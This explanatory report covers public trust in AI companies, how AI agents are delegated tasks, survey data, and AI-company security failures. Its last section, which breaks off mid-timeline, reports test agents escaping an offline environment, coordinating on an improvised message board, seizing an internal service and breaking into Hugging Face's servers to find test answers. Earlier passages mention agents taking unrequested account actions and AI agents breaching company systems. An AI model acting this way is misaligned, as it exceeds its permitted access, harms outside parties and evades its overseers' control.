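# Public trust in AI developers and the delegation of consequential tasks to AI agents

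## Trust, reliance and what an AI agent is

Public trust in AI developers is the public's willingness to depend on the companies that build artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It matters more now because earlier chatbots only answered questions, while these companies now offer agents, programs that use a person's accounts to carry out tasks. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), yet most people distrust the companies behind such products, and few would let an agent do anything important unsupervised.

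A customer of a large American bank can, for example, give an AI agent the login to a checking account and ask it to pay the rent, electricity and insurance as they fall due. Some customers have done this. In October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money, though they still let authorized software read balances (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Bank of America told customers to stop giving agents their passwords (Collins, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, 2026). One reason is the question of who bears a loss. A banking source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) explained that a payment does not count as unauthorized if the customer handed over the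 credentials.

The banks' refusal is weak evidence that agents misbehave. Dunya News relayed a report that some agents had tried to take actions nobody had asked for, but that Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, had seen no such case. JPMorgan and Schwab are also building their own money tools, so they have a commercial reason to keep others out. The customer has two separate worries: whether the agent will pay the right sum to the right payee, and what the company behind it will do with a bank login and a full record of the household's spending.

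### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can explain a bill or draft a complaint to the electricity company, but it cannot pay the bill or send the complaint. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software that gives it tools and access to accounts. Tools are functions the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to open a web page, read a file or send a message. Access to accounts lets it send emails or make payments in the user's name.

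The software runs the model in a loop. The model receives the goal and writes a request for one step. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software stops the loop. To pay an electricity bill, an agent might search the inbox for the latest invoice, read off the amount, open the bank's site, log in, choose the payee, enter the sum and confirm. Errors carry over into later steps, so an agent that picks up last month's invoice can do the rest of the task correctly and still pay the wrong amount.

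AI agents differ in where they run and what they can access. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute commands, browse the web, change files and send messages by email or WhatsApp. OpenAI's "dots" run on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The company offers them for jobs such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel.

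### Four degrees of authority

Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to act. The amount of authority varies widely, and much confusion about whether people "trust AI agents" comes from not specifying it.

| What the agent may do | With an electricity bill | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Reports the amount and due date | Makes the payment |
| Act after approval of each action | Fills in the payment, then waits | Checks payee and sum, confirms |
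| Act within preset limits | Pays listed companies up to $200 a month each | Sets the limits, handles exceptions |
| Act alone | Pays whatever appears to be due | Reads the statement later, perhaps |

Commercial products have reached the middle of this table. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for some American subscribers, lets OpenAI's agents shop if the user approves each purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users to move from approving each purchase to presetting limits by amount, category or time period (Reuters, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). Such limits already exist for businesses. Ant International, a payments company, has introduced an account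 from which agents can move money under set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026).

An AI agent that has a customer's bank password can do nearly anything the customer can do on the site, even if the customer only asked it to pay the electricity bill. The customer may believe that the agent's authority is as narrow as the instruction, but the instruction limits the agent only to the extent that the agent follows it. A spending cap enforced by the bank or card network would hold even if the agent went wrong.

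One person can also give an agent different degrees of authority for different tasks. Research on automation has long held that the right level depends on the function, and Pochampally and colleagues apply this idea to agents. The same customer might sensibly let an agent read statements on its own, pay regular bills within limits, and only make suggestions about moving savings.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

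The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Applied to AI, people trust a company or system when they are willing to depend on it even though its failure would hurt them and they cannot fully check its conduct.

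People can cooperate without trust when they are not vulnerable to each other. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a person's use of an agent with a $20 spending cap and a guaranteed refund shows little about how much they trust it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, but they won't make themselves vulnerable by telling him.

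Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust and reliance, is whether the company or system deserves to be depended on. People cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from signs. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account, trust depends on how a person perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the person's general readiness to trust.

Ability means skill within a particular domain, and it does not automatically transfer to others. A model that writes excellent software may still misread a scanned invoice. Benevolence means wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently put profit above everything else would lack integrity in the eyes of a customer who rejects that principle. The three qualities can vary independently, and a serious lack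 of any one can undermine trust.

Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity counts most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence yet of benevolence. If that holds for companies, most people would judge AI developers largely on whether their actions match their words, since they know them mainly by reputation. But Mayer and colleagues offered this as a proposition for testing, and they had in mind two people within an organization. Their definition of trust also assumes that the trusted party seems to act by its own will, which fits a company loosely and software less well.

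Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on how people depend on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems. It kept the structure of ability, integrity and benevolence but adapted it to machines as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used for that purpose. To assess purpose, users have to consider the intentions of the company that made the software, because software has no goodwill of its own.

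Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. So a survey about trust and a count of active users measure different things, and a company's user numbers do not show that people trust it.

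### Calibrated trust and its two failures

People should want their trust in a system to match what it can actually do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. Over-trust leads people to use a system when they should not. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads people to reject a system that would have helped them. Some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The public is more likely to hear about over-trust, because a grounded ship makes the news and a paper mill running a little worse than it could does not.

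Trust can be about right on average and still be too coarse to guide a decision. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An agent that gets one bill in a hundred wrong and an agent that gets one in ten thousand wrong may seem equally dependable after a few months, but only the first is likely to make a mistake over a few years. Lee and See use "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or only to the system as a whole.

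Agents make both difficult because one product does so many different things. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, argues that users lack cues about how reliable an agent is on a given task. Gu sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, into 30 types of task and found that which model tended to win differed substantially by type, which an overall ranking doesn't show. But people were voting on single answers, and an agent can write the answer people prefer and still send money to the wrong account. A cue based on these votes would therefore be more useful for choosing between chatbots than for deciding whether to give an agent a bank login.

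### The company and the system

A person who delegates bill-paying to an AI agent depends on both the agent and the company behind it, and either can fail without the other. The agent might pay every bill correctly for years while the company leaks the household's payment history, or a scrupulous company's agent might misread a decimal point.

There is evidence that people's trust in an AI company and in its agent can diverge. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organization depended on whether it seemed supportive and just. They also report no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific party. By analogy, people might think badly of an AI company but still trust its agent, or the other way round, though whether they do is an empirical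 question.

Whether users have good reason to trust an agent depends partly on the company, which controls much of what makes the system trustworthy. The company holds data, so a user whose cloud-based agent works with their inbox and bank statements depends on the company's security even while the agent is idle. It also updates the model, so a year of correct payments may have been made by a version that no longer exists. Finally, it decides what to disclose. Users may notice their own agent's mistakes, but only the company is in a position to count mistakes across all its customers, and it may prefer not to publish the number.

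ChatGPT Wallet shows how good design can shift a user's dependence from the agent to its developer. Steele reports that the agent never sees the card number because the wallet substitutes a payment token. The user therefore has much less to fear from a confused or hijacked agent, but still has to take OpenAI's word that the wallet works as described and depend on the company to keep it secure.

### What makes a task consequential

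A task is consequential if failure would harm someone's finances, health, legal standing, privacy or relationships, or would be hard to undo. Judging this requires considering how much could be lost, whether the error can be reversed, and how easily it would be noticed. If an agent pays the electricity company twice, the sum may be large, but the error shows up on the next bill and the company will credit it. But if the agent misses a small insurance premium, nothing seems amiss until the household makes a claim and learns that the policy has lapsed.

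People's trust in an agent seems to depend on more than the stakes of the task. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account, and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, students rated their trust at 3.10 on average and their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65. When it checked which file to hand in as a graded assignment, which the researchers had classed as a higher-stakes task, trust averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval only 2.40. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, including one who had told the agent to send the message, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that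 the agent went ahead without asking.

They suggest that trust dropped because the email could not be recalled and another person would see it. But the comparison is less clear-cut. The agent only identified the assignment file and never submitted it, so the student could still catch an error. The students also gave the email task the lowest score for success, 3.70 against 4.30 or more elsewhere, so part of the drop in trust may reflect dissatisfaction with the result. The researchers say that their design cannot isolate the cause. The study does support the narrower point that high stakes alone do not make people demand control.

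### From company conduct to the decision to delegate

A company's conduct affects what people delegate through several steps, and the effect can stop at any of them. The company either secures its systems and keeps its agents within bounds or fails to. The public learns of a failure if the company or someone else discloses it. What people learn may change how they judge the company's ability, benevolence and integrity, and therefore how much they trust it. Someone considering a particular task then weighs that trust against the risk they see in delegating it, which leads to risk-taking in the model of Mayer and colleagues, and decides how much authority to give the agent. A bank or an employer may still forbid the delegation. Public trust can therefore fall without reducing delegation where approvals and refunds leave users little to lose. It can also hold steady while companies become less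 trustworthy, as long as their failures stay secret.

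## How far the public trusts AI companies

Between 15% and 46% of Americans trust AI companies or AI itself, depending on the survey. Pollsters asked about different parties doing different things, which explains most of the spread. Since late 2024, AI use has grown much faster than trust on any of these measures, and trust has fallen on some.

### The main American surveys

The lowest figure comes from a survey that Anthropic, an AI company, commissioned from YouGov for its Anthropic Public Record series (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, compared with 43% for independent experts, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 19% for state and local government. AI companies ranked last. The result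 is unflattering to Anthropic's industry, but it also suits the company's proposals for mandatory independent testing.

*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a Gallup series with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, including insurers and supermarkets, so it is only a loose measure of trust in the companies that build it.

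*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses two surveys by the polling company Morning Consult. The first, on May 6, 2026, asked 1,048 adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net trust of -14, meaning that the share who distrusted them exceeded the share who trusted them by 14 points. Net trust was lower for large technology companies (-18) and the federal government (-28), and higher for banks (-7). It was positive only for respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). The second survey tracks individual brands by asking people whether they trust each one "to do the right thing". Ten leading AI brands averaged a net trust of +8.5 on that question in April 2026.

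The highest of the main figures comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, which researchers led by Rutgers University have run since October 2024. For the latest wave, they surveyed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. The overall figure was almost the same as in late 2024, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

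For each of five decisions (hiring, loans, parole, college admission and which patients get a medical procedure first), fewer than one in ten of these people would leave the final decision to AI with no human supervising it, and about half (45% to 54%) wanted no AI involved at all. For hiring, 34% accepted AI as an assistant to a human decision-maker, and 26% did for parole. Overall, 59% supported strict regulation, including majorities of both parties. The share of Americans who called themselves angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

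### Why the figures run from 15% to 46%

Anthropic asked about AI companies, while the Rutgers researchers asked about AI itself. A person who finds a chatbot dependable may still think its maker should not set the rules for the technology.

The surveys also asked about trusting companies with different things. Making decisions about the development and use of AI is close to governing, and people may not trust companies to do that even if they gladly buy their products. The federal government did barely better on the same question. Gallup asked about trusting businesses to use AI responsibly, which asks less of them and may partly explain its higher figure.

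The answer scale matters too. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a figure slightly above the range, with half of 1,090 adults trusting the information provided by AI in November 2025. But 45% had "some" trust and only 5% had "a lot". The next option below "some" was "not much". When Morning Consult asked about trust in AI generally, it offered "a little" instead, and only 37% chose "some" or "a lot". YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI at least "a fair amount" in a February 2026 poll for *The Economist*. People with lukewarm views seem to choose whichever moderate option the scale offers. The questions and dates also differ, so the scale probably accounts for only part of the gap.

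The level of trust a poll reports can also depend on how it counts "don't know" answers. Anthropic kept them in the total, so its 15% does not mean that the other 85% distrust AI companies. In Morning Consult's brand data from March and April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI, 23% distrusted it and 44% had no opinion. A pollster could truthfully report that about a third of Americans trust OpenAI, or that 58% of those with an opinion do.

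| Survey | Whom or what people were asked to trust | Sample | Share trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | 51,993, online panel with quotas, late 2025 | 15% |
| Gallup | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | US adults, 2026 | 27% |
| YouGov | AI in general | US adults, February 2026 | 35% |
| Laughlin | AI in general | 1,048 adults, May 2026 | 37% |
| Rutgers | AI, to act in the public interest | 5,154, online with quotas, July 2026 | 46% |
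| NORC | Information provided by AI | 1,090, probability sample, November 2025 | 50% |

Polls also differ in how they choose respondents. For a probability sample, pollsters select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For a quota sample, they take volunteers, usually from an online panel, until they have enough people of each age, sex and region. Quotas make the sample resemble the country demographically, but people who answer online surveys may still be unusually comfortable with technology.

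There is some sign that quota samples include too many frequent AI users. In the Rutgers quota sample, 27% of adults used AI every day. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability survey of 1,320 adults over roughly the same weeks, found that 16% used or interacted with it "almost every day", which should have been an easier standard to meet. Since people who use AI more also tend to trust it more, quota samples could overstate trust. But the lowest figure in the table comes from a quota sample and the highest from a probability sample, so sampling cannot explain the order. Anthropic's very large sample doesn't remove the possible bias from using a panel of volunteers, because its margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error.

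These figures therefore measure different things. Very few Americans want AI companies to make the decisions about AI, perhaps a third to a half have some confidence in the technology, and hardly any have a lot. None of the questions quite measures trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, since people can say they trust a company without risking anything. Changes over time within a single survey are more reliable evidence than differences between surveys.

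### Differences between companies

Morning Consult found that Americans distrust "AI companies" on balance but on average trust the individual brands, partly because most people have no opinion about most of these brands. The table shows five of them, with the percentage who trust each one recalculated among people who had an opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
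|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% | -0.6 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | -2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% | -5.0 |

Seven of the ten leading brands lost net trust over the year. Elon Musk's xAI lost the most, 5.5 points, and only Gemini gained substantially. Google's reputation may account for some of that gain. Laughlin says Google's standing helped Gemini rise in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand of all.

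The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, places Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Yet the two have almost the same net trust in Morning Consult's data, about +8 and +9. These results are easier to reconcile if the comparison excludes people with no opinion, because far more people have no opinion of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Anthropic's good reputation may therefore come from a fairly small, attentive group, and it could change as more people hear of the company.

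People also seem to trust an AI product and the company that makes it to different degrees. ChatGPT had a net trust of +18 in the United States, about twice OpenAI's. YouGov polled people in Britain about ChatGPT ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing, and TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes the response as largely positive. This evidence is modest, and some people may like ChatGPT without knowing who makes it, in which case they have not judged the company.

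Morning Consult asked people which statements about AI companies they agreed with. While 24% agreed that the products help people do their jobs more effectively, only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Johnson (2026) likewise writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders to decide in society's interest. But only 28% in the Morning Consult survey agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither view of the leaders. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Americans credit AI companies with more ability than integrity, but many have not made up their minds about either.

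### Age and party

Young adults are losing trust fastest. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In Morning Consult's brand data, average net trust was lowest among Generation Z (+4.1) and highest among millennials (+17.7).

However, NORC found in late 2025 that 73% of adults under 30 used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives, more than any other age group. Their trust in the information it provides, at 55%, was also as high as any other group's. So the young may distrust AI companies more than the information AI provides. Worry about work may contribute to their distrust of the companies, but it can't explain why they stand out. Axios reports that 42% of Generation Z expect AI to harm job opportunities and wages for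 people like them, compared with 39% of Generation X and 33% of millennials.

The evidence conflicts for people in their thirties and early forties. NORC found them the least trusting age group, at 42%, and attributed this to the "informed skepticism" of people who remember earlier technology bubbles. Morning Consult found roughly the same generation the most trusting. That conflict makes NORC's explanation hard to accept, and a sample of 1,090 leaves only a few hundred people in each age group. Older adults are more predictable, with 48% of those aged 65 and over telling Morning Consult that they did not trust AI at all.

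The partisan shift in the Rutgers survey also appears in other polls, in a milder form. Morning Consult found that Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in the latest edition. The gap for Anthropic, which clashed with the Trump administration over safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, is only 1 point. Gallup's results are a partial exception, since Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35%, although they remained the most trusting group.

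Axios reports that the shift happened over the two years in which the White House changed hands. Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions by more than ten points each, which an ordinary change in the companies' conduct is unlikely to explain. Much of the trust in AI that people report seems to follow political allegiance, and a stable national average can hide large changes within each party. Comparing polls from before and after a security failure therefore requires checking each party separately.

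### Other countries

Americans trust ChatGPT less than people do in most of the 28 countries Laughlin compares. Net trust was +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India and +56 in Brazil, but +18 in the United States, +11 in Britain and +3 in Canada. Over the year it rose in most countries for which Laughlin gives a trend but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Laughlin concludes that the problem lies almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world. This is too strong a claim about levels of trust, because net trust was about +10 in Sweden and the Netherlands, lower than in the United States.

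Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles several international surveys. In one, Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 and found that 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The share who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 81% in Singapore to 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. Yet a Pew Research Center survey that spring found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". The two pollsters' results differ by 13 points on nearly the same question, so small differences between countries may not mean much.

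A University of Melbourne survey in the same volume covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly, and 40% to 48% trusted it. The survey was online, and its Nigerian sample leaned toward educated city-dwellers, so it probably exaggerates the contrast, though Stanford HAI notes that the differences persist after adjusting for age and education.

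British attitudes look much like American ones. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans. When YouGov asked British adults how their trust in AI had changed over a year, 20% said it had increased, 24% said it had decreased and half said it had not changed. But Britons' net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in the year to April 2026, another case of a product doing better than AI in general.

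Distrust has not stopped Britons from using AI. Half use it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that 74% of British consumers had used it recently, while trust in companies and governments to manage AI data remained low. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025), 29% of adults trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks and 43% did not.

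### Why people use what they distrust

The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while confidence stayed at 46%. By Morning Consult's figures, chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in AI brands at first rose along with use, from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 that October, then dropped to 8.5. The claim that trust is falling while use rises therefore fits the period since late 2025 better than the whole period.

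The growth in use may also be less steady than it looks. Annenberg found that near-daily use fell from 22% to 16% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Most respondents took part both times, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain this. Summer holidays may be a cause, since near-daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, but it also fell by 5 or 6 points in every older group.

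People who use AI tend to trust it more than people who do not. NORC found that 80% of daily users trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 20% of people who had never used it. NORC takes this to mean that trust and use reinforce each other, but one survey cannot show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to start using it. Distrust does seem to keep some people from using AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% of respondents named a lack of trust in its content as a barrier to using it, making this the most common barrier. Still, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried about AI.

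Usefulness is the best-supported explanation for why people use AI they distrust. Anthropic compared 14 workplace tasks and found that people were more willing to involve AI in those they thought it did well. But nearly half wanted no AI in their own work even for research and data analysis, where they rated it most capable. People may also feel safe using a tool they distrust because they trust themselves to catch its errors, as Morning Consult's +16 for "yourself" suggests. That confidence is partly misplaced. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about it correctly. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted in the past week on an AI answer they hadn't checked.

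Job requirements account for much of the use of AI at work. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If nearly all of those required to use AI do so, they make up up to 70% of workplace users. But job requirements cannot explain why 68% of all adults use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024.

None of these surveys directly tested whether habit or a lack of alternatives explains why people use AI, so the evidence on both is thin. Anthropic came closest by asking people how much disruption they would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow. About a fifth of those who feared becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, as did about a third of those who didn't, which comes to roughly a quarter of Americans when the two groups are weighted by size. Most people in late 2025 therefore thought they could do without AI fairly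 easily. That counts against habit as the main explanation, though people often underestimate their habits. In Morning Consult's survey, 23% said AI companies were forcing their products on consumers. These people may be using AI because it was added to software they already had.

More experience with AI does not seem to make people less worried about their data. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, as did 68% of people who had not used it in the past month. The two groups differed more on education, where 31% of heavy users and 49% of non-users expected harm. People can see for themselves whether a chatbot explains a subject well, but they learn almost nothing from daily use about how the company stores and protects what they type.

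## Security failures at AI companies and how they were disclosed

People mostly learn how well an AI company protects data and controls its agents when a failure is made public. The known failures from 2023 to early December 2026 are of three kinds: exposure of users' data, intrusion into a company's own systems, and harm to outsiders by a company's agents. These kinds overlap, since intruders often take customers' records, so it makes sense to sort each case by who stood to lose the most. Harm to outsiders, the newest kind, became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that agents it was testing had broken into another company.

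### Exposure of users' data

In one of the earliest cases, a software bug caused ChatGPT to start showing some users the titles of other people's conversations on March 20, 2023. OpenAI took the service offline the same day. Four days later, it disclosed that for nine hours the bug could also have shown subscribers another subscriber's name, email address, billing address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their card. OpenAI said this information may have been exposed for 1.2% of the subscribers active during those hours. It fixed the bug, added checks that data went only to the user who had requested it, and wrote to the people concerned.

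In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the exposure, and Wiz published its findings on January 29. Nobody has established whether someone with malicious intent had found the database first.

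In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google was listing thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some of them about users' health and personal lives. The users had ticked a box that made a shared chat discoverable, but many probably didn't expect strangers to find it. OpenAI removed the option within about a day. In August, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in search results. These are security failures only in the loose sense that users lost their privacy, since there was no break-in and the software worked as its designers intended.

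In November 2025, a breach at Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze visits to its developer site, exposed data about OpenAI's business customers. Mixpanel noticed on November 9 that an attacker had copied a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

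Companies that run AI models on behalf of other businesses also had security failures in 2026. A user's data may pass through one of these hosts without the user knowing. Fireworks, a host with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, criminals took billing information and access credentials. In the second, they came in through an outside cloud provider and took datasets as well. Fireworks hired investigators, revoked the stolen credentials and notified the affected customers. One of them, the workplace software maker Notion, then had to warn its own customers.

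Prompt theft is hard to notice because the customer still has the prompts and nothing stops working, so researchers at the security company Dragos set traps. Between July and November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and login credentials that no one else had reason to use. Strangers opened the addresses and tried the credentials (BagheeraAltered, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, 2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' prompts to many different hosts, then dropped three hosts and withdrew 125 services from its "Zero Data Retention" category, which is for services that promise not to keep prompts (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). Some of the customers whose data was stolen had therefore probably chosen a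 host for its privacy.

### Intrusions into the companies

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times published the story in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff heard it. The delay may not have harmed customers, but it kept relevant information from outsiders trying to judge how well OpenAI guarded its technology.

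Anthropic had a different kind of intrusion in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had released it only to selected partners such as Apple and Goldman Sachs. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that a handful of people reached the model through a contractor's system and had been using it since its launch. Anthropic did not confirm that it was investigating until the press had the story.

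Some of the intruders in 2026 were security researchers. In September, staff of the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, which International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of security testing. In October, a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

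According to Anthropic's statement, as summarized in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the researchers saw meeting notes, pay details and internal messages, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access that same day.

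Seo and Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, report that Anthropic told South Korea's privacy regulator that Cathedral got in on October 8 and that Anthropic noticed on October 10, so "the same day" means two days after the intrusion began. The exposed records included names, email addresses, usage and spending for more than 100 Korean business accounts. Anthropic reported the intrusion to the regulator on October 31 and to its business customers on November 7, four weeks after noticing it and 12 days after it appeared in the news. Anthropic may have needed that time to work out whose details were in the files. Cathedral belonged to Anthropic's program for outside security researchers, but Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral has since confirmed in writing that it deleted the data.

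### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in an environment that it intended to keep off the internet. Agents got out of that environment and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

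No person had told the agents to break into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to the test, which contained tasks that may have no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

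OpenAI and Hugging Face published what they knew in stages, and the earliest events came out last.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | August 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | August 26 |
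| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service; tests resume two days later | August 26 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | July 16 |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face | July 21 |

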